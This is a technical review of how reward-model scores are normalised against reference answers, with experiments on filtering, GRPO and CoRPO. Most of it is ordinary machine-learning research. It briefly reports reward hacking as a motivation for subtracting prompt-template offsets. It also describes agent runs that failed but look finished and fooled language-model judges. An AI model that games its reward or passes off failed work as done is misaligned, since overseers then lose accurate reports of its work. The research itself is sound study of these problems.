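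Using only one of the two parts was clearly worse. The centred score alone lost 0.08 to 0.35 points, and a predictor that gave every answer to a prompt the same value lost 0.09 to 0.32. For the two Skywork models, knowing which prompt an answer belonged to was more useful than knowing how far it beat its references. The same-value predictor averaged 3.05 and 3.15 for these models, against 2.94 and 2.95 for the centred score.

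### Evidence that the average is partly an error

The strongest evidence that a prompt's average score is an error to remove comes from HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer. The part used here has two answers per prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variance in scores lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share was between 34 and 64 per cent for the six main reward models. For the human ratings of the same answers, the estimate was −1 per cent, which is zero apart from sampling error. The reward models' scores therefore differed greatly between prompts, although the annotators saw no consistent difference.

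The human figure may partly reflect how the answers were rated. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the answers to a prompt one after another, while HelpSteer's rated each answer independently. People who see two answers together may mark them partly against each other, which would push each prompt's average towards the middle of the scale. The two datasets also differ in where the answers came from and who rated them, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

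On HelpSteer itself, the human share is 26 per cent and the reward models' shares range from 45 to 65 per cent. Part of this gap comes from noise in the human ratings. Only one annotator rated each answer, and disagreement between annotators adds variation within prompts, which lowers the share between prompts. Correcting for this noise raises the human share to between 32 and 55 per cent, depending on how reliable a single annotator is assumed to be. The reward models may therefore exaggerate the differences between HelpSteer prompts only a little.

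A share of variance doesn't show whether the differences between prompts match human ratings, so the authors split each prompt's answers into two halves and compared the reward model's average on one half with the human average on the other. On HelpSteer, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31. The human averages for the two halves correlated at 0.38, so the reward models' averages were only somewhat worse than people's own ratings at predicting how people would rate other answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding correlations were all within 0.08 of zero.

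Prompt length is one identifiable source of error. The authors split 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts (those without an earlier conversation) at the median length. All 17 reward models and judges in this comparison gave lower average scores to answers on the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excluded zero for 15 of them. Human ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. For 10 of the 17, the drop was reliably larger than the difference in human ratings.

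But length and the number of turns in the conversation together explained only 1 to 24 per cent of the variance in average scores for the six main models. A user could correct for length directly, without subtracting everything else in the prompt average.

The authors also replaced every prompt with one generic instruction and scored the answers again. The scores still clustered by original prompt, because answers to the same question share a topic and often a style. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts. Much of the clustering therefore comes from the answers' text alone, while the useful part of the average depends on how well the answers fit their prompt. Subtracting the reference mean removes this useful part along with the clustering that comes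 from the text.

On HelpSteer2, centring didn't raise the average rating of the selected answers for any of the six models. It might have been expected to help there, because the human ratings have almost no prompt-level component. However, this is a weak test, with only one other answer per prompt to serve as a reference.

Removing the prompt average should also help when comparing language models that have answered different prompts. In 20 trials, the authors gave five language models different mixtures of prompts and ranked the models by average score. Centring never reduced the average agreement with a large judge's ranking and raised it by up to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, but every confidence interval included zero.

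Raw scores also transferred imperfectly from one dataset to another. Thresholds that kept 30 per cent of one half of the HelpSteer answers kept 26 to 35 per cent of the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46 to 60 per cent for five of the six reward models. The extra answers weren't obviously worse, even though the increase looks like a drift in the scores' zero point. The accepted answers had an average rating between 3.2 and 3.4, about the same as on HelpSteer. The change would therefore have been a much bigger problem for someone who could only accept a fixed number of answers than for someone who cared about their average rating.

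### Training on correct, shuffled and missing averages

These comparisons use finished reward models, which differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of the prompt average, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each.

All versions learned the differences between ratings on the same prompt. The first version also learned to match each prompt's average score to its average rating. The second had the same kind of target, but the authors shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, so each prompt received a target that belonged to another. The third had no target for the average. The authors trained every version with five random seeds and tested it on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping 30 per cent of the answers:

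| Target for the prompt average | 0.6B: mean rating kept | 0.6B: pair accuracy | 1.7B: mean rating kept | 1.7B: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.20 | 74.2% | 3.23 | 76.1% |

The models with no target for the average had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes, but the models with correct targets selected better answers, by 0.10 points at the smaller size and 0.12 at the larger. The models with correct targets did better than both alternatives with every seed. A developer who chose a reward model by pair accuracy would have picked a worse one for filtering.

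The shuffled version rules out that any target for the average helps, for instance by keeping scores within a narrow range. All three versions used training settings chosen for models trained with correct averages, which may have given the version with correct averages some advantage.

In a second experiment, the authors trained on pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 and selected from the HelpSteer pool. The correct targets again gave the best results, but they also improved the ranking within prompts, so the comparison is less clean. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs had the lowest average of the four at the larger size, 3.04 against 3.22 for the correct targets.

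The authors then centred the scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from this second experiment, after training two of the three versions again. The average rating fell by 0.14 points for the models with correct targets and by 0.16 for those with no targets, but only by 0.07 for those with shuffled targets. The smaller drop for shuffled targets makes sense, because training had partly replaced useful averages with useless ones, so centring removed less information. More surprisingly, the averages of the models with no targets also contained information about quality, even though their training loss placed no constraint on prompt averages.

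It is still unclear whether better selection produces a better language model. In a preliminary test, the authors filtered a training pool once by raw score and once by centred score, and the two selections shared only about 46 per cent of their answers. They then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each selection. Neither of the two judges reliably preferred one resulting model to the other.

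The test was too weak to show that the two filters are equally good. Both fine-tuned models won only 50 to 51 per cent of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training had no visible benefit whichever filter supplied the data. The judges were also unreliable on such similar answers. When the authors swapped the order of the two answers, one judge gave the same verdict on 22 to 27 per cent of prompts and the other on only 8 to 12 per cent.

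A higher average rating also might not help, because selecting by raw score fills the dataset with prompts on which most answers are already good. A language model may learn more from a rare good answer to a hard prompt, and centring tends to keep more of those. *Poolwise* measures the quality of the selected answers, not their value for training.

### Can the average be predicted from the prompt?

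The models trained without a target produced useful averages, which suggests that a single network gives its offsets some structure. Hasanaliyev and colleagues studied that structure directly, using 4,000 prompts on coding, maths, instruction following and general chat. They had five language models write 32 answers to each prompt and scored the answers with three reward models, all trained on pairs. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a prompt's average score from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's text.

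On prompts held back for testing, the formula explained 46 to 59 per cent of the variance in average scores for one reward model, 29 to 45 per cent for the second and 22 to 44 per cent for the third, depending on which language model wrote the answers. No formula could do this if each prompt's offset were arbitrary. The authors speculate that reward models may learn a single scale because they see many prompts with few answers each during training. They also speculate that answers that score badly on any prompt, such as refusals, may help align the scales of different prompts.

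The formula predicted much less well on maths, where the distinction between a correct and a plausible answer is sharpest. For the second and third reward models, it explained at most 18 per cent of the variance among maths prompts, and in one case it did worse than guessing the same average for every prompt.

A prompt's average score can be predictable without being informative, because an offset that depends on topic or length is just as easy to predict from the prompt as real differences in quality. In *Poolwise*, a similar formula explained 7 to 31 per cent of the variance in the reward models' averages on HelpSteer2, although the human ratings did not differ consistently between prompts.

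Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected score, after allowing for the cost of running it. This worked better than sending every prompt to the same model or choosing a model at random. But the method compares the models' average scores on the same prompt, so the offset cancels. The result therefore shows only that one can predict which model will answer better. It doesn't show whether a high average across all the models means that the prompt is easy or that the reward model scores answers to it too high.

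The same method worked on 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a reward has no prompt offset, so a prompt's average is its pass rate. This test is better evidence that a prompt's difficulty can be partly predicted before anyone has answered it. A user with a verifier for some prompts could, in principle, predict pass rates for the rest and use them to judge how much of a reward model's average to keep.

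### Subtracting an offset or learning an absolute scale

In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat part of the score as an error to remove. They are concerned about the reward hacking that results when a reward model relies on simple patterns. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the method learns an offset tied to the prompt template during RLHF and subtracts it from the rewards before the language model trains on them.

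This doesn't conflict with the *Poolwise* results. Centring removes information that matters for filtering a dataset with the corrected scores but not for this kind of training, because subtracting an offset leaves the best policy unchanged. A learned offset might remove less information than a reference mean does, because it need not reflect the quality of a particular set of answers, but *Poolwise* doesn't test one.

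A further option is to give the scores a common meaning from the start. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models on 186,000 answers from real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model read the user's next message and classified the reaction on a scale from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and the authors discarded most reactions that were unclear. The reward model learns the probability that the level y exceeds each of the three lower levels, and its score is the expected level:

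R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. That score is meant to represent the same degree of satisfaction on every prompt, and it is calculated without reference answers.

To test this, Peng and colleagues took 948 further answers with positive or negative reactions and computed one AUROC over all of them. WildReward clearly beat several reward models trained on pairs. But it had an advantage, because the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and the same labelling method as its training data. A model can also raise its pooled AUROC by giving lower scores on requests that tend to leave users unhappy, whatever the answer.

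In the *Poolwise* test, WildReward had no such advantage. Selecting by its raw scores gave an average helpfulness of 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models, and centring the scores lowered that average by 0.165 points. So training for comparable scores didn't make WildReward better than ordinary reward models at choosing across HelpSteer prompts. Two of those ordinary models, trained only on pairs, reached averages of about 3.24 and 3.27.

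User satisfaction also has its own offsets. People often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so every proper answer to such a prompt tends to get a low mark. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels of this kind. Their smaller model preferred the proper refusal in only 28.5 per cent of test pairs without the correction, and in 90.4 per cent with it. But the correction also reduced accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer, from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent.

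## What happens when most of the reference answers are wrong?

When every answer is either correct or wrong, a short calculation shows what the reference mean contains. Suppose that a share p of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are correct. Wrong answers score c on average, where c is the prompt's offset, and correct answers score c + Δ. The score gap, Δ, measures how far apart the reward model puts correct and wrong answers. The reference mean is then

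μ = p · (c + Δ) + (1 − p) · c = c + pΔ

After centring, correct answers have an average score of (1 − p)Δ and wrong answers an average of −pΔ. The two averages are still Δ apart, so answers to the same prompt compare as they did before, but both averages now depend on p, the fraction of reference answers that are correct. With Δ = 1, correct answers average 0.9 on a prompt that the reference policy solves 10 per cent of the time, and 0.1 on one that it solves 90 per cent of the time.

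### A correct answer against a wrong answer to another prompt

Take a correct answer to prompt A and a wrong answer to prompt B, and assume that both prompts have the same Δ. The average difference between their scores is

raw gap = Δ + c_A − c_B
centred gap = (1 − p_A)Δ + p_BΔ = Δ(1 − p_A + p_B)

Centring widens the gap if the second expression is larger than the first, which happens when

c_B − c_A > (p_A − p_B)Δ

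The left side is the undeserved advantage that the reward model's offset gives to prompt B, and the right side is the advantage that A's references deserve because more of them are correct. Centring removes both, so it helps this pair only if the undeserved advantage is larger. Any offset in B's favour is enough if the two prompts are equally hard, but the offset has to be large if A is much easier.

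For example, let Δ = 1, let the offsets be equal, and let the reference policy solve A seven times in eight and B once in eight. Assume that scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for correct answers and for wrong ones, and that both reference means are known exactly. The raw gap between a correct answer to A and a wrong answer to B is 1, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so the wrong answer scores higher about 8 per cent of the time. Centring reduces the gap to 1 − 7/8 + 1/8 = 0.25, and the wrong answer then scores higher about 36 per cent of the time.

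Centring helps the opposite kind of pair, a correct answer to B and a wrong answer to A, because it widens their gap to 1.75. But such pairs are scarce, since correct answers to B and wrong answers to A are both rare. With equally many answers to each prompt, the full picture is:

| Pair | Share of all correct–wrong pairs | Wrong answer scores higher, raw | Wrong answer scores higher, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
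| Correct on A, wrong on B | 49 in 64 | 8% | 36% |
| Correct on B, wrong on A | 1 in 64 | 8% | 1% |
| Both on the same prompt | 14 in 64 | 8% | 8% |
| All pairs | 64 in 64 | 8% | 29% |

The pooled AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.71. Z-scores do no better, because the reference scores have the same standard deviation on both prompts, 0.60, so dividing by it does not change any comparison. A typical correct answer to A is at about the 56th percentile, and a typical wrong answer to B is at about the 44th.

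Equal offsets favour the raw scores. If the offsets vary at random between prompts, raw scores also misorder more pairs. For pairs with the correct answer on A and the wrong one on B, raw scores become as bad as centred ones once the offsets' standard deviation reaches about 1.9, nearly twice the score gap.

### Four situations that a low or high pass rate can hide

In this model, the references' standard deviation is

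s = √[ p(1 − p)Δ² + σ² ]

where σ is the standard deviation among correct answers and among wrong answers, still 0.5 here. The table gives the z-scores of an average correct answer and an average wrong answer. Where the reference policy never produces one of them, the candidate has to come from another source.

| Reference answers | Score gap Δ | Average correct answer | Average wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
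| All wrong | 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 in 8 correct | 1 | 1.46 | −0.21 |
| 7 in 8 correct | 1 | 0.21 | −1.46 |
| All correct | 1 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 in 8 correct | 3 | 2.36 | −0.34 |
| 1 in 8 correct | −1 | −1.46 | 0.21 |

If the references are all wrong, a z-score only measures how an answer's score compares with the scores of wrong answers, and one of the wrong answers will still rank highest. With normally distributed scores, the highest-scoring of eight wrong answers has an average z-score of 1.42. Standardising the eight against their own mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does, raises this to 1.58. An average correct answer to a prompt with one correct reference in eight has almost the same z-score, 1.46. Raw scores separate the two better when both prompts have the same offset, because the highest-scoring wrong answer averages 0.71 above the offset and the correct answer averages 1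 above it.

When the references are all correct, an ordinary correct answer scores about zero. A user who accepts only answers with a z-score of at least 1 then rejects 84 per cent of the reference policy's correct answers. On a prompt the policy never solves, the same rule accepts 16 per cent of its wrong answers.

Wrong references can also be useful when correct answers are rare, if the reward model scores correct answers far above wrong ones. The wrong references then provide a baseline for ordinary failures, and a correct answer stands out against it. With Δ = 3 and a pass rate of 1 per cent, an average correct answer has a z-score of 5.1, while the best of eight wrong answers averages about 1.2. A low pass rate alone therefore does not make a relative score useless. Problems arise when the score gap between correct and wrong answers is small compared with the spread among wrong answers.

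In the last row of the table, the reward model prefers the error that most references share, so Δ is negative. A trick question with an obvious wrong answer could have this effect. Centring and z-scores preserve the mistake, so a rare correct answer looks unusually bad. Adding references would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong standard. The reward model that Dughmi and colleagues tested on competition maths often failed to beat chance, so this may happen fairly often on hard problems.

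The reference policy's fresh answers pass a percentile threshold equally often on solved and unsolved prompts, so we can't use the acceptance rate to detect any of the four situations, even when every accepted answer to a prompt is wrong.

### How often are most of the references wrong?

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, published unusually detailed counts. Their method trains a language model on maths problems and needs a bank of reference answers from the starting model. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 24 answers to each of 16,254 problems, and a program checked them:

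| Correct answers out of 24 | Share of problems | References with no readable final answer | References with a readable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 36.69% | 77.30% | 20.33% |
| 2–5 | 19.42% | 63.56% | 22.98% |
| 6–11 | 5.76% | 52.19% | 13.06% |
| 12–23 | 19.13% | 17.38% | 1.94% |
| 24 | 18.99% | 0% | 0% |

Over a third of the problems had at most one correct reference, and almost a fifth had only correct ones. On average, about 40 per cent of a problem's references were correct, which makes the set look much more balanced than the table shows. Judging from the percentages, about 57 per cent of the problems with at most one correct reference had exactly one, and the rest had none.

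Suppose a user applies a percentile filter that keeps the top quarter of the answers to each problem, six out of 24, and the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. From the counts above, at least five of the six kept answers would still be wrong for each problem in the lowest group, and at least one for each problem in the next. Across the whole bank, at least 34 per cent of the kept answers would be wrong despite the perfect ranking. Yet the problems with 12 or more correct references contain enough correct answers for the user to keep the same number without any wrong ones.

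Not all the wrong answers in this bank are plausible, though. Most of the failures in the lowest group had no final answer that the program could read. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models write), so many of these probably stopped before they were finished. A reward model could easily give those low scores, but they are a poor standard of comparison. If the reward model scores every finished answer above every unfinished one, a wrong solution beats at least 77 per cent of the references in the lowest group, on average, just by being finished.

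The shares depend on the model and settings as well as the problems, since a larger model or a longer limit would solve more of them. Other combinations of model and settings also give large shares. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that the same model, with a limit of 3,072 tokens, failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 maths problems, or 15 per cent. During their training runs, 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers were either all correct or all wrong.

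How often most of the reference answers are wrong also depends on the benchmark. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-3B answer each question ten times. It got at most one answer right on 12 per cent of a sample of school-level word problems, 27 per cent of a set of high-school competition problems and 65 per cent of a sample of olympiad problems.

### Are reward models less accurate on problems with low pass rates?

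The mixture model kept Δ fixed while p changed. In practice, problems that are hard for the reference policy may also be hard for the reward model to judge, in which case a low pass rate would come with a small score gap.

Li and colleagues break down the accuracy of best-of-n selection by pass rate, grouping 500 competition problems into five levels by how many of ten trial answers were correct. For each problem, they compared three ways of choosing from 128 sampled answers: a majority vote on the final answer, a reward model that scores whole answers, and another that scores individual steps. The table gives the percentage of problems at each level for which each method chose a correct answer.

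| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Whole-answer reward model | Step-by-step reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 or 10 of 10 correct) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (0 or 1 of 10 correct) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |

On the hardest problems, both reward models beat the majority vote by a wide margin. They also beat it on the hardest school-level problems, scoring 12.9 and 30.6 per cent against 3.2 per cent for the vote. The vote fails because the most common answer is usually wrong, but a reward model can identify a correct answer that appears only a few times, even when most of the reference answers are wrong.

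The reward models' choices at level 5 were wrong about four times in five. If scores are normally distributed, the top answer of 128 has an average z-score of about 2.6 whether or not it is correct, so its normalised score would be about the same at level 1 and level 5.

The figures at level 5 could be low even if the reward models discriminate as well there as at other levels. Some of those problems had no correct answer among the 128 samples, and where there was one, it had to outscore over a hundred rivals. Agnihotri and Kapoor report a result with the number of rivals fixed. Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that returns the probability that an answer is correct. When exactly one of eight answers was correct, the judge scored it highest 59.3 per cent of the time. Using the underlying language model's ordinary next-word probabilities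 instead gave 52.3 per cent, and chance would give 12.5 per cent.

Both judges therefore did much better than chance but still ranked a wrong answer first in over 40 per cent of these groups. The mixture model with Δ = 2σ, as in the worked example, ranks a wrong answer first about 29 per cent of the time when only one of eight answers is correct.

The new judge had an AUROC of 0.956 over all answers in the main training run. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight, its AUROC was 0.89. The drop suggests that hard problems are harder to judge, but both figures pool answers across problems, and the wider range of difficulty in the full set can inflate the 0.956. The authors work for the company that built the judge, and they ran each training experiment only once.

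*Variation in Verification* (2025) divides problems into four equal groups by difficulty and measures how often language models, acting as verifiers, accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. The verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the candidate answer with their own. In the hard group, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1 per cent of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

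In the mixture model, Δ shrinks because the scores of correct answers fall towards those of wrong ones. Normalisation can't restore the difference. If the verifier makes the same mistake as the reference policy, Δ may become negative, because the verifier accepts the common error and rejects the correct answer.

Li and colleagues found, by contrast, that for most problems the top-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples, and that common errors rarely scored highest. They suspect that reward models handle unusual answers poorly because their training pairs contain few of them. Part of the result would occur with any reward model, since every wrong answer is rare on a problem that the answering model nearly always solves. But the result does show that a positive Δ can be misleading. The average correct answer may score well above the average wrong one even when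 a single unusual wrong answer has the highest score, and therefore the highest z-score, of all the samples.

Failed attempts can also look successful. *OSReward* (2026) tests language-model judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. On the full test, the judges were right about 90 per cent of the time. On a harder set in which 70 per cent of the runs had failed, every judge's accuracy fell by between 20 and 43 percentage points. The best judge scored 69.7 per cent, about the same as one that always answers "fail", and the average was 52 per cent. The most lenient judges accepted almost every failed run.

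This set concentrates on failures whose records look like finished tasks, so the higher failure rate alone can't explain the drop. That focus explains how these judges differ from the verifiers in *Variation in Verification*, for which wrong answers weren't consistently harder to reject on harder problems. A problem can be hard without producing persuasive mistakes. When the mistakes are persuasive, a reference set made up mostly of failures will contain many high-scoring wrong answers, and a correct candidate may not stand out.

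### How a failure can earn a positive training signal

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, a group with only wrong answers has an average of 0, so every advantage is zero. As *POPE* (2026) notes, the model then learns nothing from that problem. With a graded reward, the best of the wrong answers scores above the average and gets a positive advantage.

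Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, regard this as a basic flaw of GRPO on tasks where correctness is objective. If failed answers have negative rewards, a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever

group average < R(failed answer) < 0

They studied it in a task where the language model itself acts as a verifier. Qwen3-8B reads a question and two answers, one correct and one wrong, and rates each at −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward depends on the rating of the correct answer minus the rating of the wrong one:

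| Difference in ratings | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0 | −1.0 |
| −4 to −3 | −2.0 |

In one of their examples, the model rated the correct program −1 and the wrong one 1. The correct program's score minus the wrong one's was −2, so the reward was −1. But the group average was −1.125, so the mistaken judgement got an advantage of −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125. A group of eight has this average if, for instance, seven attempts earn −1 and the other earns −2. GRPO would then make all seven mistakes more likely because the eighth was worse. In one batch from early in training, 18 per cent of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

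The repair, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the baseline:

baseline = max( minimum reward of a correct answer, group average )

Here the baseline has a minimum of 0, so the mistaken judgement in the example gets an advantage of −1 instead of +0.125, and no failed attempt can get a positive advantage. Once the group average rises above 0, the method is the same as GRPO, and successful attempts are compared with one another. Only about 30 per cent of attempts used the group average as their baseline early in training, but the share later rose to 80 per cent.

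The floor also reduces the advantage of a rare success. In a group with an average reward of −1.125, an attempt with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 2.125 under GRPO but only 1 under CoRPO. Garg and colleagues see this as a benefit, because it stops a few lucky successes from causing very large updates.

The example makes the repair look more powerful than it is on average. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected update unchanged, as an earlier section showed. On a very hard problem, CoRPO's baseline is nearly always the constant 0. Suppose a model gives two equally likely wrong answers, with rewards of −1 and −2. With a baseline of 0, training penalises both but penalises the worse one more, so on average the better one gains as much probability as it would with a baseline of −1.5.

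When most of the reference answers are wrong, a less bad wrong answer becomes more likely because the reward scores it higher than the others. On these problems, CoRPO changes the individual updates, which matter because real training takes large steps based on a few samples. Garg and colleagues describe baselines as mainly controlling how aggressive the updates are.

### What CoRPO gained

Garg and colleagues trained one pair of models to judge programs and another pair to judge maths solutions, then tested each model on both tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful judgements over 16 attempts per test item and, in brackets, the percentage of items with at least one success.

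| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Programs | 67.1 (87.8) | 65.5 (87.2) |
| Programs | Maths | 60.2 (88.8) | 61.7 (90.1) |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0 (89.3) | 61.5 (88.4) |
| Maths | Programs | 47.0 (83.4) | 47.2 (83.9) |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the task it was trained on and slightly better on the other. The differences are too small to establish Garg and colleagues' conclusion that it learns more general habits of reasoning. The maths test has 157 items and the programming test 196, so the largest gain in the share of items with at least one success, from 88.8 to 90.1 per cent, amounts to about two items. The results also don't isolate the effect of refusing to reward failures, because the same floor shrinks the updates from successes too.

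The repair is harder to apply to an ordinary reward model. In this experiment the reward came from known labels, so 0 separated success from failure on every item. A reward model trained on pairs has a different offset on each prompt, so a single floor would be too strict on some prompts and too lenient on others. Garg and colleagues leave the choice of floor open for uncalibrated rewards, but suggest a value near the score at which a judge would nominally call an answer correct, adjusted for the average reward on problems of medium difficulty. The floor therefore still requires a zero point shared across prompts, or a verifier that can supply one, even though normalisation was supposed to remove that need.

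### When credit for a better failure is harmless

Rewarding the best of several wrong answers may be reasonable if it really came closer to a solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on the 1,758 hard problems. Answers that matched the answer key got a reward of 1. A wrong answer got half of its progress score, which is the judge's estimate of the share of steps that come before the first error. They then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the one with the highest progress score had a positive advantage. Between 42 and 51 per cent of the groups in the run had only wrong answers.

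After 50 training steps with partial credit for failures, the model solved 75.7 per cent of 500 test problems, compared with 75.3 per cent after training on the answer key alone and 72.2 per cent before training. The confidence interval for the difference between the two rewards is −1.3 to +2.1 points, so partial credit brought no clear benefit and did no visible harm.

One reason may be that the progress score contained real information about the wrong answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed solutions and had the starting model finish each one again from just before and just after the step that the judge identified as the first error, with four attempts from each point. The success rate was 13.3 per cent from before the step and 6.9 per cent from after it. For randomly chosen steps, the two rates were about the same. The reward also kept every wrong answer below the correct ones by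 never giving it more than 0.5, a safeguard that a reward model lacks.

Replacing the answer key with the judge's own probability of correctness removed the safeguard. Correct answers then had an average reward of 0.73 and wrong answers 0.41, a gap of only 0.32. The trained model solved 74.1 per cent of the test problems, compared with 75.3 per cent for the model trained with the answer key, although the difference could be due to chance.

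Credit for a readable answer works in a similar way in the method of Cheng and colleagues. They give 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong answer and 0 for an unreadable one. Like some of the methods in an earlier section, theirs trains on single answers by regression and estimates the constant Z(x) from the references. The target for an answer's log-probability, relative to the starting model, is

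r / β − log Ẑ(x),  with β = 0.2

If 19 of the 24 references are unreadable and the other 5 are readable but wrong, Ẑ is 1.14 and the target makes a readable wrong answer 1.45 times as likely as before. If one of the unreadable references were correct instead, Ẑ would be 7.28 and the target would make the same wrong answer 0.23 times as likely as before. One correct reference therefore reverses the training signal for that answer, and with a pass rate this low, it is partly luck whether the sample contains one.

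## How do too few or too similar reference answers distort the result?

Normalised scores depend partly on chance, because users estimate the reference policy's mean, spread and percentiles from a small sample of answers. Suppose the policy's scores on a prompt have a true standard deviation of σ, counting correct and wrong answers together. The mean of m references then typically misses the policy's true mean by about

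σ / √m

For the percentile, let u be the probability that the candidate scores at least as high as a fresh answer from the policy. The estimate counts how many of the m references the candidate matches or beats, so it moves in steps of 1/m and has a standard error of

√[ u(1 − u) / m ]

The table shows how slowly these errors shrink:

| References | Error of the reference mean | Error of a median candidate's percentile | Chance that a 90th-percentile candidate beats every reference | Chance that no reference is correct, if p = 0.05 |
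|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 0.50 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.50σ | 0.25 | 66% | 81% |
| 16 | 0.25σ | 0.13 | 19% | 44% |
| 64 | 0.13σ | 0.06 | 0.1% | 4% |

An error in the mean reference score shifts all candidates judged against the same references equally, so it can't change their order. Across prompts, the error acts as a new offset for each prompt. Even if the references have the same average quality on every prompt, centring makes the offsets smaller only when the standard deviation of the original offsets is greater than σ/√m, the standard error of the mean reference score.

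Percentiles have too few steps when m is small. Suppose a user wants to keep the top tenth of answers and so requires a percentile of at least 0.9. With four references, only answers that beat all four qualify, and they all tie at a percentile of 1. A fresh answer from the reference policy beats all four one time in five, so the user keeps twice as many answers as intended.

Having few references also makes the z-score unreliable because the spread, s(x), is poorly estimated. If scores are normally distributed, s(x) from four references is less than half the true spread about 20 per cent of the time, which more than doubles the z-score for any given distance from the mean. With 16 references, the chance is below 1 per cent.

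### When the sample happens to miss every correct answer

Chance in sampling the references matters most when correct answers are rare. With a pass rate of 5 per cent, a set of 16 references has a 44 per cent chance of containing no correct answer (0.95¹⁶ = 0.44). To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, a user needs 59 references at that pass rate and 299 at a pass rate of 1 per cent.

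A missing correct answer barely moves the reference mean but changes the spread considerably. Take the previous section's example of a reward model that discriminates well, with a score gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 among correct answers and among wrong ones. The z-score of an average correct candidate then depends on how many correct answers the 16 references contain:

| Correct references | Probability | Candidate's z-score |
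|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.4 |

Every row uses the same candidate and reward model. The percentile varies less here because the candidate outscores nearly all the wrong references in every row, so its percentile is always at least 14/16, or 0.88.

### Leaving the candidate out of its own mean

GRPO and similar methods save on sampling by making every answer in a group a reference for the others. The group mean r̄ then includes the candidate's own score, which shrinks the centred score, as an earlier section noted. If the group has m answers and r̄₋ᵢ is the mean of the other m − 1 scores, then

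rᵢ − r̄ = [ (m − 1) / m ] · ( rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ )

An answer that beats the average of the others by 1 gets a centred score of 0.5 in a group of two and 0.94 in a group of 16. If all groups have the same size, every centred score shrinks by the same factor and no comparison changes. If the sizes differ, selecting answers across prompts favours those from larger groups.

The remedy is to subtract the leave-one-out mean r̄₋ᵢ. This requires no extra samples, because r̄₋ᵢ = (m · r̄ − rᵢ) / (m − 1).

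Including the candidate affects z-scores more strongly, because an unusual score also raises the standard deviation. In a group of m answers, no z-score can exceed √(m − 1), however far the answer's score is above the rest. The limit is 1.73 for a group of four and 2.65 for eight, so a user who accepts only z-scores of at least 2 would reject every answer in a group of four. Leaving the candidate out of the standard deviation removes the limit, but the z-score is then undefined if all the other answers have the same score. For example, if rewards are 0 or 1 and only one answer in eight is correct, the other seven all score 0 and the correct answer has no defined z-score.

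### Do more references help?

Matrenok and colleagues, whose method trains on percentiles, varied the number of references when training a Llama 8B model on the Magpie-Air dataset. They measured the average reward of the trained model's answers to test prompts over three random seeds. The reward rose steadily with more references when the reference policy had written the training answers, but one to three references were nearly enough when a stronger model had written them.

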